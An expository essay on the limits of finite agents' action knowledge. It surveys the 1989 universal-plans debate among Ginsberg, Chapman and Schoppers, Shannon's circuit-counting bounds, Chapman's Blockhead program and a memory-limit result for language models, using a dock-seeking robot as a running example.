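# Why no finite agent can know the best action in every situation, and how correcting errors can still reach a goal

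## What it would mean to know the best action every time

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, count people, robots and computer programs as agents. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in the textbook section *Agents and Environments*, add dogs, worms, lamps and corporations. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, another section of the same textbook, they point out that no agent knows everything. Agents also have finite memory and, in the real world, limited time.

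A finite agent might meet far more situations than it can remember. One answer to how it can still do well is that it can't know the best action for every situation but doesn't need to, because it can act on rough knowledge and correct its mistakes as it goes. These two claims come from different authors, and each has opponents.

### Observation, action and what the agent keeps

An agent works in a loop. Its sensors deliver an observation, it takes an action, the action changes something (or fails to), and the sensors deliver the next observation.

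Suppose, for example, that a small robot has to reach a charging dock 20 paces away. It has ten on/off sensors. Four are bumpers, one on each side, and four detect a light on the dock, one for each direction. Another comes on when the battery is low, and the last when the robot touches the dock. An observation is the state of all ten sensors at one moment, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible observations. The floor is a grid of squares one pace wide, and at each step the robot can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is.

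A history is the whole sequence of observations up to now. Some definitions also include the agent's own actions. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), for example, defines a history as an alternating sequence of actions and observations. The past matters because the current readings are often not enough to decide what to do. When all four light sensors are off, the sensible action can differ between two cases even if all ten current readings are the same. If the east sensor was on a moment ago, something, perhaps a pillar, has probably come between the robot and the dock, and the dock is still to the east. If no light sensor has been on since the start, the robot has no evidence of where the dock is.

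A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. If h_t is the history at step t, a policy f gives the action a_t = f(h_t). Russell and Norvig call such a rule a mapping, and Poole and Mackworth call it a transduction. Abel and colleagues call the rule itself an agent and use "policy" for something narrower. Such a rule exists as a mathematical function whether or not any machine could follow it.

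Machines cannot keep histories of unlimited length. What a finite agent does keep is its agent state, which for Abel and colleagues covers everything inside it: memory, parameters, update rules. At each step the agent computes a new state from the old state, its last action and the new observation,

s_t = u(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

and then chooses its action from s_t alone. Whatever the state has lost can no longer affect what the agent does. If two histories leave it in the same state, it will treat them alike, even where the best actions for them differ.

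Poole and Mackworth describe a program that buys a household's toilet paper. It buys four dozen rolls when fewer than five dozen are left and the price is under 90% of its average over the last 20 days. It buys one dozen when fewer than a dozen are left, and otherwise buys nothing. To follow this policy exactly, the program has to remember 20 days of prices. A simpler version keeps only a running estimate of the average and adjusts it with each new price. This estimate gives more weight to recent prices than the 20-day average does, so the simpler program may sometimes buy on a day when the original would have waited, though this hardly matters for toilet paper.

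The goal supplies the standard for judging an action. For the robot, the goal is to reach the dock in as few steps as possible. An agent has action knowledge, for a given history and goal, if it has the action that serves the goal best, and its action knowledge is perfect if this holds for every possible history. ("Action knowledge" is a label of convenience and not an established term.)

### Best in fact and best on the evidence

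"Serves the goal best" can mean the action that would in fact turn out best, or the action with the best prospects given what the agent has sensed and what it knew at the start. Choosing the first every time takes omniscience, while choosing the second takes only rationality. Russell and Norvig illustrate the distinction with a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées. There is no traffic, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet crushes him. His decision to cross was still rational, because such crossings nearly always go well and he could not have foreseen the door. They add that a pedestrian with radar to detect falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational.

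The robot can have the same kind of bad luck without any aircraft. Say that the straight way to the dock, the one of 20 paces, leads through a doorway six paces off, and that the way round takes 28. The robot cannot sense from its starting square whether the door is open, but its builder has stored in it the fact that the door is open nine days in ten. If the door turns out to be shut, the robot has to walk six paces there, six back and then the 28, which makes 40. On average, then, trying the door costs

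0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22 paces,

and that beats 28. The robot heads for the door. Today somebody has shut it, and the robot walks 40 paces where 28 would have done. The choice was sound, and it turned out badly.

An agent can still be at fault for failing to look. Russell and Norvig consider one that crosses a busy road without checking for traffic, and so has not perceived an approaching truck. They think crossing is irrational, partly because it is too risky without looking and partly because an ideal agent would have looked first. Looking is itself an action, and its benefit must be weighed against the time it takes. If the robot could learn the state of the door by waiting one step for a signal, it would need an average of 1 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 28 = 21.8 steps. This is slightly better than the average of 22 without waiting, so waiting would be the best action. If the signal took two steps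 to arrive, the average would be 22.8 and the robot should go without waiting.

The claim about finite agents is interesting only in the evidence sense. In the other sense, no agent, finite or not, has perfect action knowledge, since even a robot with unlimited memory would know no more about today's door. Perfect action knowledge therefore has to mean knowing, for every history, the action that the history best supports. This requires much less, and it is not obvious that a finite agent must fall short. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, accept that perfect rationality does not require omniscience, since the agent works out its prospects from its own beliefs. But they say that no perfectly rational agent exists in any non-trivial environment, because choosing an action takes computation, which takes time.

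### Storing the answer, having a rule for it, working it out

An agent can know the best action for a history in at least three ways. It can have the answer stored, have a short rule that yields it, or work it out when needed.

The simplest way to know the best action every time is to store it in a table with a row for every history. The agent finds the row for its own history and reads off the action. Russell and Norvig consider this a hopeless way to build an agent, but they concede that an agent with such a table would do exactly what its designer wanted. In the planning literature, Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, coined the term "universal plan" for a related idea, a plan made in advance that prescribes an action for every possible situation. The environment's behavior then determines which part of the plan the robot carries out.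 *Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989), the best-known attack on the idea, defines a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of primitive actions. A primitive action is one that the agent can carry out at once, so "stop and think" does not count.

Ginsberg uses "situation" to mean the sensor readings at one moment, without their history, and he assumes that these readings are enough to determine what to do. Under that definition, the robot's table has only 1,024 rows, but the robot must take the same action whether the dock's light has just vanished behind a pillar or has never appeared. Chapman (1989) objects on similar grounds in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that a system with some memory can act differently on the same readings.

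A short rule can replace a very long table. Russell and Norvig's example is the square-root key on a calculator. A table of correct answers to 15 decimal places would be enormous, but a few lines of program can compute them instead. To find the square root of x, the program starts with the guess z = 1 and repeatedly replaces z by z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. For the square root of 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216, and the last is within 0.000003 of the true value. The robot might likewise use the rule "move towards the lit sensor unless the bumper on that side is on". This rule gives an action for a great many histories, but it may not give the best action for all of them.

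Ginsberg distinguishes an agent that stores the whole plan explicitly from one that computes the entry it needs, for example with a planning program. A robot with a map of the building could search for the shortest open route once it found the door shut. Computing an answer takes time, however. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that will always choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Under tournament rules, such a program does not play best, because it runs out of time and loses.

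A finite agent can meet a different standard, called bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run. Such a program always exists. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess. An agent can therefore be as good as its hardware allows and still not know the best action in every situation.

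These ways of having the answer have different drawbacks, so an objection to one may not apply to the others. An agent that calculates its actions doesn't have to store a large table, while an agent with stored answers can avoid a slow calculation by finding the right row. Showing that perfect action knowledge is out of reach therefore requires ruling out the table, the rule, the calculation and their combinations, which are what people tend to build. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended stored reactions as a way of using memory to save time. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) then distinguished plans that specify an action in all situations from plans that do so in only some and serve mostly to keep the results of earlier planning. *Execution Architectures and Compilation* (Russell, 1989) proposed that a system might become more competent,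 efficient and flexible if it could convert its knowledge from one form to another.

### The two claims

The first claim is that no finite agent can know the best action in every situation. This cannot hold for every goal, since a robot whose goal was to stand still would always know what to do. Russell and Norvig's example of an easy case is a clock, which senses nothing and is nearly always right, though it shows the wrong time after its owner flies from California to Australia. The claim must therefore be limited to goals for which the best action depends on the history in a great many ways. If histories can be any length, there are infinitely many of them, and the claim is that no finite agent could succeed even in principle. If their length is limited, the list of histories is finite but far too long for any memory, and the claim is that no one could actually build such an agent.

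The second claim is that an agent can reach a goal without always knowing the best action, as long as its later actions correct more error than they add. On an open floor, each right step brings the robot one pace nearer to the dock and each wrong step takes it one pace further away. It arrives as soon as its right steps outnumber its wrong ones by 20. If one step in every four is wrong, this takes 40 steps, 30 right and 10 wrong, which is twice as many as it would need without mistakes.

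This kind of repair requires the agent to check its results. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, does not count a robot as reactive if it follows a plan without checking that its operations have had their intended effects. She regards such behaviour as acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings. Even an agent that knew the best action every time would need to check, because motors slip. *Agents and Environments* describes a robot that is commanded to travel at one metre per second due east but goes only roughly that fast and roughly east. An agent with a perfect policy would notice this and adjust, because its policy takes in each new observation. The second claim is that a much rougher policy can also succeed by observing and adjusting.

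There are roughly four views on these claims. Ginsberg holds that the table of answers grows exponentially with the complexity of the surroundings, so an agent must do some of its thinking when it acts. Chapman replies that an agent never needs most of the table, because the world has so much structure and a little memory helps so much. Others hold that rough knowledge is enough for an agent that keeps correcting itself. Their critics answer that errors can pile up faster than the agent repairs them, or can lead it into a trap, a situation from which no later action can reach the goal. For example, the robot might take one wrong step and fall down an open stairwell.

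## The case that no finite agent can hold all the right actions

### Counting the histories

Suppose that an agent can receive k different observations at each step. It has k possible histories after one step, k² after two and k^T after T, so a table with a row for every history up to step T has

k + k² + … + k^T

rows. For the robot k is 1,024, and each further step multiplies the number of histories by about a thousand. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 histories of length 10 and 2 × 10^90 of length 30. A common rough estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^80. If the robot's builder could write one row on each atom, the atoms would run out at step 27, and the way round to the dock takes 28.

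This count leaves out the robot's own actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same history, so its actions can be worked out from the observations. The first observation fixes the first action, the first two observations fix the second action, and so on. If the robot sometimes chose at random, the same observations could go with different actions, and the table would need a row for each combination. Ten observations have nine actions between them, so with five actions to choose from, the number of rows would be multiplied by 5^9, or nearly two million.

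Many of these sequences could never happen. If the dock's light can reach only one of the four light sensors at a time, the robot has 320 possible observations instead of 1,024. That helps very little, since the possible sequences then outnumber the atoms at step 32. Even in a building so predictable that only four observations could follow any history, the sequences would outnumber the atoms at step 133.

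Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent keeps a list of all its observations and looks up that list in such a table. They estimate that the table for an agent that only plays chess would have about 35^100 rows, or roughly 2.5 × 10^154. They add that the designer would need a very long time to fill in the table, and that an agent with all its answers built in would not know what to do if its surroundings changed unexpectedly. An agent that learned the rows for itself would take forever to learn them all.

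This agent is impossible because its table grows a thousandfold with each step. The list of observations needs little memory. Each of the robot's observations is ten bits, so 30 of them take 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes. One megabyte could hold 800,000 observations, about nine days' worth at one step a second.

So no agent can store its answers in a table with one row per history, unless the histories are very short or there are very few observations. The count doesn't rule out a short rule that covers all 2 × 10^90 histories.

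### Counting the short rules

Ruling out short rules takes a different argument, namely that there are too few of them to express every possible plan. Ginsberg made this argument about universal plans in 1989. His agent has *n* on/off sensors and *a* on/off actuators, one for each primitive action. He assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur, so there are 2^*n* situations, and a plan has to say which actuators to switch on in each.

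The next step is to count the plans. Each situation can have any of 2^a combinations of actuators, and the choice in one situation does not restrict the choice in another, so the number of different plans is

(2^a)^(2^n).

With two sensors and one actuator this is 2^4 = 16. With 20 sensors and one actuator it is 2^1,048,576, a number with 315,653 digits.

Ginsberg then counts the machines that could carry a plan out. He takes the machine to be a circuit of g gates, each with two inputs and one output. A gate has four possible combinations of inputs and can answer each with on or off, so there are 2^4 = 16 types of gate. Every gate has two inputs to connect and every actuator has one, which makes 2g + a connections. Each of them can come from any of the g gates or any of the n sensors. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

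16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a).

A circuit carries out only one plan. To have a circuit for every plan, the builder needs at least as many circuits as plans, and that sets a minimum for g. With 20 sensors and one actuator, taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides turns the condition into

4g + (2g + 1) × log₂(g + 20) ≥ 1,048,576,

and the smallest g that meets it is 30,986. Circuits of about 31,000 gates are therefore the smallest that could cover all the plans. Slightly smaller ones don't cover most of them either. With 30,000 gates, the circuits reach fewer than one plan in 2^36,000. Almost every plan for 20 sensors needs more gates than that.

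Ginsberg states his result as "on the order of 2^n" gates, which would be about a million for 20 sensors. That figure is loose by a factor of about 34, but the growth is still exponential, which is what his argument needs.

Long before universal plans, Claude Shannon proved a similar result for telephone relays in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). He considered networks of relay contacts, which are switches that are open or closed depending on n on/off variables. He proved that for large n, almost all functions of n variables need at least about 2^n/n contacts, which is about 52,000 for 20 variables. The first few values had suggested much slower growth, with 1, 4, 8 and 14 contacts for one, two, three and four variables.

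The expression for contacts also holds for gates, as Beame (2008) proves in *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity*. Ginsberg's figure is lower because Ginsberg counts two circuits as different even if they differ only in how their gates are numbered. Beame divides by the number of ways to number the gates, which leaves fewer circuits and raises the minimum to about 45,700 gates for 20 inputs. Beame also states a result of Lupanov's that no function needs much more than 2^n/n gates. A typical plan therefore needs about as many gates as the worst one, and a good circuit is only about n times smaller than the full table.

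| On/off readings | Situations | Gates for a typical plan, by Ginsberg's count | Shannon's 2^n/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 | 102 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 31,000 | 52,000 |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 2.0 × 10^7 | 3.6 × 10^7 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^10 | 2.7 × 10^10 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 6.7 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |

The circuit can easily handle the robot's ten sensors if the robot acts only on their current readings. But if its action depends on its last ten observations, the circuit must take 100 readings as input, and a typical plan needs more than 10^27 gates.

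### What the count says about calculation

An agent that calculates each action when it is needed is still limited by the length of its program. The program can use the same gates over and over, so the number of gates does not limit it in the same way. But there are at most 2^p programs of p bits, and there are 2^1,048,576 plans for 20 sensors and one actuator. Fewer than one plan in 2^99 therefore has a program even 100 bits shorter than the table. This holds however long the program runs and whatever method it uses, whether it looks answers up, applies a rule, searches a map or does some of each.

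For 20 sensors the conclusion has little practical effect, since a table of 1,048,576 bits takes 128 kilobytes. For 40 sensors the table takes about 137 gigabytes, which a large computer can still hold. For 100 it takes more than 10^29 bytes. Whether exponential growth makes the table impossible to store depends on how many readings matter to the decision.

Ginsberg saw that his argument might also seem to show that planning is impossible, because a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates and the same count applies to it. He thinks planning is possible because people evidently solve such problems by figuring out what to do, and he hopes that a machine could copy their methods. He admits that this reply is delicate and relies on the world behaving in predictable ways. He also concedes in effect that if thinking succeeds where a short stored plan would fail, the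 right actions are not a typical function of the readings, because no program of reasonable length can compute a typical function, with or without thinking.

### Plans that are only roughly right

Ginsberg argues that settling for a nearly correct plan, such as one that moves a robot 1.5 inches when the ideal distance is 1.6, doesn't avoid the exponential growth. Even if a builder lumps all the actions together, so that the circuit only has to decide whether to act at all and a is 1, the number of gates still grows exponentially with n. The figures above show this growth, since they all assume a single actuator.

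This covers plans that are slightly wrong everywhere, but a plan could instead be exactly right in most situations and quite wrong in the rest. *Universal Planning* has no calculation for that case, but *Information Theory and the Complexity of Switching Networks* (1975) examines how much simpler a circuit can be if some entries in the table may be changed. The counting argument gives a lower limit. Suppose that a plan for 20 sensors may be wrong in a tenth of all situations. Each circuit then serves for every plan that differs from its own in at most a tenth of the entries, and there are at most 2^(0.469 × 1,048,576) of those. Covering every possible plan therefore still requires at least 2^(0.531 × 1,048,576) different circuits, and there are that many only if circuits can have about 17,300 gates, which is more than half the 31,000 needed when no errors are allowed. Being right in half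 of the situations takes no computation if the plan makes a single yes-or-no decision, because either "always act" or "never act" is right at least that often.

### The baby and the blocks

This argument is about typical plans, so it applies to real agents only if the plans they need are like typical ones. To support that, Ginsberg relies on examples, including chess. A universal plan for winning by a tactical combination has to include a reply to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves, good and bad. Moving one piece by one square can change the right reply completely, so he sees no reason why the replies should fit into a reasonable number of gates.

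Ginsberg's other example uses Schoppers's own scenario against him. Schoppers had imagined a robot stacking blocks in a room where a baby wanders about, knocking them down and moving them, and had argued that planning for surprises in advance is worthwhile in such an unpredictable place. Ginsberg imagines himself in the robot's position, trying to stack two blocks at a particular spot. He sets down the first, and the baby moves it while he is getting the second. He puts the second block down, returns the first to its place and goes back for the second, and the baby moves the first again. Ginsberg says he would probably then try something else. He might carry both blocks at once, take the second block over first and hope the baby leaves it alone, or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on where the baby is and whose baby it is, since he can discipline his own more effectively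 than someone else's. The right action therefore depends on a great many readings, not just those about the blocks.

The example is good evidence that the decision depends on many things, but much weaker evidence that it needs a large circuit. Suppose an agent has to act exactly when an odd number of its 20 sensors are on. Flipping any one sensor always reverses the right action, yet 19 gates are enough to compute it. The first gate compares two sensors, and each of the others compares the result so far with one more sensor. The baby example would support Ginsberg's conclusion only if the many relevant facts combined in a way that no short rule could capture. Ginsberg asks what reason there is to believe that they don't. That is a fair challenge to Schoppers, who should have argued that real problems have compact plans, but it doesn't prove that real problems lack them.

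### A task that defeats any finite memory

For one kind of task, we don't need to guess whether the plan is typical. The task's rule is very short, but a finite agent still fails because it can't remember the information the rule requires.

Suppose that before the robot sets off, a lamp flashes b times, each time to the north or to the south at random. The robot then comes to b forks in a row. At each fork it must take the branch that matches the corresponding flash, with the first flash for the first fork and so on, and nothing at the forks shows which branch is right. There is no hidden door in this example, so the history determines the best action at every fork. This is action knowledge in the evidence sense.

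Let the robot have m bits of memory, with m less than b. It can be in at most 2^m different states when the flashes end. From then on it senses nothing new, so its state at that moment settles every turn it will take, and it can produce at most 2^m different sequences of turns. There are 2^b equally likely sequences of flashes. At most 2^m of them can therefore end in a perfect run, and the chance of one is at most

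2^m / 2^b = 2^(m−b).

With one bit of memory and two flashes, the robot gets at most two of the four sequences right. With 10 bits and 20 flashes, its chance of getting a randomly chosen sequence right is at most 1 in 1,024. Tossing coins doesn't help, because a coin-tossing agent is a random choice among agents that don't toss coins, and each of those has the same limit. An agent that could use all m bits of its memory to store the first m flashes, and guess the rest, would reach this limit exactly.

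Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the general form of this result for language models with fixed-size memory. A model reads a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D and then has to repeat it. If the model has |S| possible states, its error rate is more than 1 − |S|/D^L. The limit applies only to memory that depends on the input, so it holds however large the program is and however long each step takes. This is the reverse of Ginsberg's problem, where the agent has its readings but lacks a short enough rule for using them.

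For any m there is a longer string, so no finite agent can do this task at every length. This proves the first claim in its strict form for this goal. Abel and colleagues include the same restriction in their definition of a bounded agent, which has only finitely many states.

Jelassi and colleagues compared such models with transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer keeps its whole input available, so its working memory grows with the length of the input. They proved that a small transformer can copy very long random strings, since the number of parameters it needs grows only as the logarithm of the string's length. This doesn't contradict the limit for finite agents, because the transformer's memory isn't fixed. Any machine that runs one has finite memory, so the limit still applies to the machine.

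They also trained both kinds of model to copy random letters. The models practised on strings of up to 50 symbols until they made no mistakes, and were then tested on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of the models with fixed memory fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while that of the transformers fell much more gradually. The fixed-memory models probably didn't fail so early because they ran out of memory. By the paper's estimate, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000. The models seem not to have learned to use the memory they had. The theorem limits how well an agent could do with its memory, but a trained agent may do far worse than that limit.

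### When forgetting costs nothing

The copying task is hard because every history calls for a different sequence of turns. A different task may be easy even with the same infinity of histories. If the robot only has to take the northern branch at a single fork when the number of northern flashes was odd, one bit of memory is enough for it never to make a mistake, however long the flashing lasts. Half of all possible histories leave that bit in one state and half in the other.

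A finite agent therefore has to merge histories, but a merger does harm only where the best actions differ. Two histories can safely share a state if, whatever the agent senses afterwards, some action is best for both at each later step. The condition has to cover later steps because two histories with the same best action now can have different ones ten steps later. For example, the robot's best action during the flashing is always to stay where it is, but by the time it reaches the forks it can't recover what it has forgotten.

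When the best actions differ, the loss depends on how much and how often they differ. Suppose the robot has no memory and all four light sensors are off. Nine times in ten, the dock's light has just disappeared to the east, and going east is best. One time in ten, the robot has never seen the light, and going east wastes four steps. If it always goes east, it lacks perfect action knowledge but wastes only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 steps on average.

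Robot builders discovered early on that two situations can produce the same sensor readings but require different actions. McCallum calls this perceptual aliasing in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent with some memory can have the same problem if it doesn't remember enough. McCallum points out that the obvious remedy, keeping a fixed number of recent observations, is often a poor one. With too few observations, the agent still confuses situations it ought to separate, but as more are kept, the number of internal states for which it has to learn and store an action grows exponentially. Keeping four observations would give the robot 2^40 states, about a trillion, when all it may need from the past is which light sensor came on last. Most tasks also need more memory at some steps than at others, so no single length is right throughout.

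### No particular environment

The copying task is a specific example of a goal, but the circuit count provides no specific example. Shannon called his argument "a pure existence proof" because it shows that small networks cannot compute every function but doesn't identify one that they miss. Finding one is very difficult. Zwick (1991), in *A 4n Lower Bound on the Combinational Complexity*, proved that certain functions of n inputs need about 4n gates, including the function that tests whether the number of inputs that are on is divisible by three. Umans, in the undated lecture slides *Circuit Lower Bounds*, gives 4.5n as the best lower limit then known for any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For 20 inputs, these formulas give 80 and 90 gates. Nearly every function of 20 inputs needs more than 30,000, but mathematicians could prove only a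 tiny fraction of that number for a specific function of practical interest.

Shannon also compared his theorem with real telephone equipment. If the functions in telephone circuits were typical, a relay in a circuit with many variables would need an enormous number of contacts. In practice, almost all relays had fewer than 20 contacts. The average was perhaps seven or eight in a sender, a piece of exchange equipment that carries out many functions, some of them of many variables. Shannon explained that the functions engineers meet are "far from being a random selection", because designers can often choose simple functions and most of what people want from a circuit is logically simple. He found that a typical function is extremely chaotic, with no symmetries or other relations that would make it easier to build.

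The best policy for a given agent may resemble a relay circuit or a chaotic function, depending on the agent's goal and surroundings, and counting circuits cannot show which. This was Chapman's main objection to Ginsberg. Ginsberg claimed less than the phrase "(Almost) Universally Bad Idea" in his title might suggest. He held that an agent cannot practically work out in advance its response to every situation it might meet, but said he would not try to argue the same about all the reasonably likely situations, or even the vaguely likely ones.

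## The case that regularities make most of the table unnecessary

Ginsberg's count applies to typical plans, and Chapman replied that nobody needs typical plans. He pointed out that the same argument would prove vision impossible, because it would require a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. It would also prove that the work in business data processing grows exponentially with the number of records. Both conclusions are false. The functions that people want to compute have a lot of structure, and a good program uses it to do exponentially less work.

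He argues that structure helps in two ways. Many theoretically possible inputs never occur, and an agent can sort the rest into a few kinds with little computation and treat all inputs of the same kind alike. Even without the inputs that never occur, the table soon outgrows any memory, so most of the saving has to come from the sorting. For example, a payroll program runs the same few lines of code on every employee's record, so ten times as many employees require roughly ten times as much work.

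Chapman's other reply was that an agent can have memory, which Ginsberg's universal plans lack. He cites a proof by John Tsotsos that a visual system working upwards from the pixels, with no memory and no limits on what the picture may contain, needs circuitry that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. With a small amount of memory, the circuitry need only grow linearly.

*Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003) uses a two-state puzzle to show how much a little memory can help an agent. The two states look identical to the agent. In the first, action A earns a point and moves the agent to the second, where A loses a point and leaves the agent where it is. Action B earns a point in the second state and moves the agent to the first, where B loses a point and leaves the agent where it is. Without memory, an agent that always chooses A earns at most one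 point and then loses one at every step, and an agent that tosses a coin each time breaks even on average. With one bit of memory, an agent can alternate between A and B and earn a point at every step after at most one loss at the start.

### Blockhead

Ginsberg had named a task he thought was too hard for universal plans. The agent has to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements, and a universal plan needs an action for each. Nils Nilsson of Stanford had written such a plan, but he gave his agent special sensors that reported how much of the word it had built and which block to move first to uncover another. Ginsberg was hardly surprised that a plan was possible with those sensors.

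Chapman answered with a program called Blockhead, which he wrote in one day. (It is unrelated to the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment of the same name, in which a machine converses by looking up each reply in a vast table.) He made the task larger, with 45 blocks, and more general, with Blockhead having to copy whichever stack is furthest to the right. Forty-five blocks can form a single column in 45! orders, or about 10^56, and Blockhead acts correctly in every arrangement. It chooses its actions with a circuit of 152 gates, whereas an arbitrary yes-or-no rule for that many situations would typically need more than 10^53 gates.

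The circuit has five markers, each pointing to one spot in the picture, and a visual system gives it information about only those spots rather than the whole arrangement. The circuit receives whether a marker is on a block, on the table or in free space, which letter is on the block, and whether two markers are at the same spot. It can move a marker onto another marker, a set distance in some direction, to the next object in some direction, or to any spot that fits a description, such as a block with an "e" on it. It can also put one marked block on another or on the table.

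Blockhead builds the copy from the bottom up. It puts the first marker on any block, moves it down one block at a time until it reaches the table, then back up one. Next it moves the marker right, from object to object, until there are no more objects, which leaves the marker on the bottom block of the rightmost stack. If that block's letter is "e", Blockhead puts a second marker on an "e" block to use in the copy.

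That block may have others on top of it, so a third marker climbs from it to the top of its stack. If the second and third markers end up in different places, the block is covered. Blockhead then moves the topmost block onto the table, where a fourth marker always stays, and repeats this until the "e" is clear. It puts the "e" in place, uses a fifth marker to track the top of the copy, and moves the first marker up one block to read the next letter. When the first marker reaches free space, the copy is complete.

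Such a small circuit is enough because Blockhead ignores nearly everything. When Blockhead digs out a block, it doesn't matter which blocks are on top. Blockhead never records them, so it treats a vast number of arrangements as the same. A conventional planning program would start with a list of every block's position, so it would have to distinguish arrangements that call for the same action.

### What the 152 gates leave out

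The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which in principle takes in pixels but actually reads the positions and letters directly from the simulated world's data. It therefore never has to find the edge of a block, recognise the shape of a letter or cope with a blurred image. Chapman admits that the system ignores most of the interesting problems of vision.

The exponential growth hasn't moved from Blockhead's circuit into its visual system. To find a block with an "e", the visual system has to compare each spot in the picture with a description, so the work grows with the size of the picture and not with the number of arrangements. Ginsberg had already observed that a plan can be very short if a sensor reports, in effect, "You should take action 1 now", but Blockhead's sensors do much less than that. Chapman cites evidence that human vision has the same basic operations, except for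 the handling of letters, for which he suggests substituting colours. Real vision would make Blockhead much harder to build, but the circuit still wouldn't need 10^53 gates.

Blockhead also needs the blocks to stay in view. It can forget where they are because it can look again. If someone showed it a stack of 45 random letters and then took the stack away, it would have to remember about 212 bits, and it has nowhere to store them. As in the task of the flashing lamp and the forks, the information would be gone by the time the agent needed it.

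Blockhead acts correctly in the sense that it always completes the copy, but it may not use the fewest moves. Suppose two blocks have the right letter, one clear and the other buried under six others. Blockhead may pick the buried one and make six needless moves. It therefore lacks perfect action knowledge for the goal of copying the stack in as few moves as possible.

A compact plan probably can't always find the fewest moves. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom report a theorem of Selman's about universal plans that always lead to a shortest solution. Even for stacking blocks, the size of these plans must grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes of increasingly hard problems. Researchers widely believe that it doesn't collapse, meaning that the higher classes contain harder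 problems than the lower ones.

### Storing reactions to save time

Schoppers defended the stored plan itself in *AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989), which also published Ginsberg's attack, Chapman's reply and Ginsberg's rejoinder. He treated a universal plan as a cache that stores a reaction for each class of situations, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again. This shortens the average time the agent takes to choose an action, but it uses more memory. He thought Ginsberg was arguing for one extreme, in which the agent takes more time to save space. Schoppers considered both extremes undesirable, but he was willing to use more space than Ginsberg was.

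Five years later, he estimated how much space such plans need. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, objected that Shannon's and Ginsberg's estimates treat the sensors as independent. If only w situations can occur, the average plan grows as w/log w. That is still hopeless for stacking blocks, because N blocks have about N^N arrangements, or 2.5 × 10^74 for 45 blocks. But his actual universal plans for that task grew only as N³, and 45³ is 91,125. (These are rates of growth, so the real sizes also depend on constant factors.)

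The saving comes from variables. The rule "if x is on the block you need, put x on the table" holds for every x, so one line does the work of 45. Schoppers also worked out the saving for tasks in general. Let each action have p preconditions, v of which introduce a new variable with b possible values. Without variables, the plan would have to spell out each of those v preconditions b times, so it would branch p + (b − 1)v ways at each level instead of p. Variables therefore reduce the expected size from w/log w to

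(w / log w)^(1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v)).

With three preconditions, one of which introduces a variable with ten possible values, the exponent is about 0.44. A plan of size 10^28 would then shrink to roughly 10^12, which is still very large.

Describing situations by their features also makes many table entries unnecessary. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. The robot can be in five locations, the laboratory has five degrees of tidiness, and four yes-or-no facts describe the mail and coffee, which makes 5 × 5 × 2^4 = 400 states. The robot can hand over coffee whenever it is in the user's office and has coffee. That one condition covers 40 of the 400 states, whatever the state of the mail and the laboratory.

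Ginsberg doubted that caching dealt with the main difficulty. Schoppers's doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (1989), likened such plans to the programs that control industrial processes. According to Ginsberg, the thesis showed a saving of about 30% in the time needed to find the right stored plan. Ginsberg thought this saving was modest and expected the greater difficulty to be deciding what to do when no stored plan fits.

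In his rejoinder, Ginsberg thought that he, Schoppers and Chapman agreed on the distinction between plans that cover every situation and caches that cover only some, although Chapman would object to the word "plan". The distinction makes Schoppers's position harder to defend. If a cache has gaps, something else must fill them, such as a planning program, and if it has none, it is a complete universal plan and there must be some special reason why it is compact.

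Jonsson and Backstrom thought neither side had settled the matter rigorously enough, so they sought a proof about a minimal kind of success. They required a universal plan only to reach the goal in a finite number of steps, by any route, from every situation where the goal is reachable. Such a plan is easy to construct if it can be very large. A tree that checks one yes-or-no fact at a time gives the answer for n facts after n checks, but it can have 2^n endings. It is also easy if the agent can be very slow, since a planning program of fixed size can search for a shortest solution and output its first action. They proved that some families of problems have no such plan that is both small and fast, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

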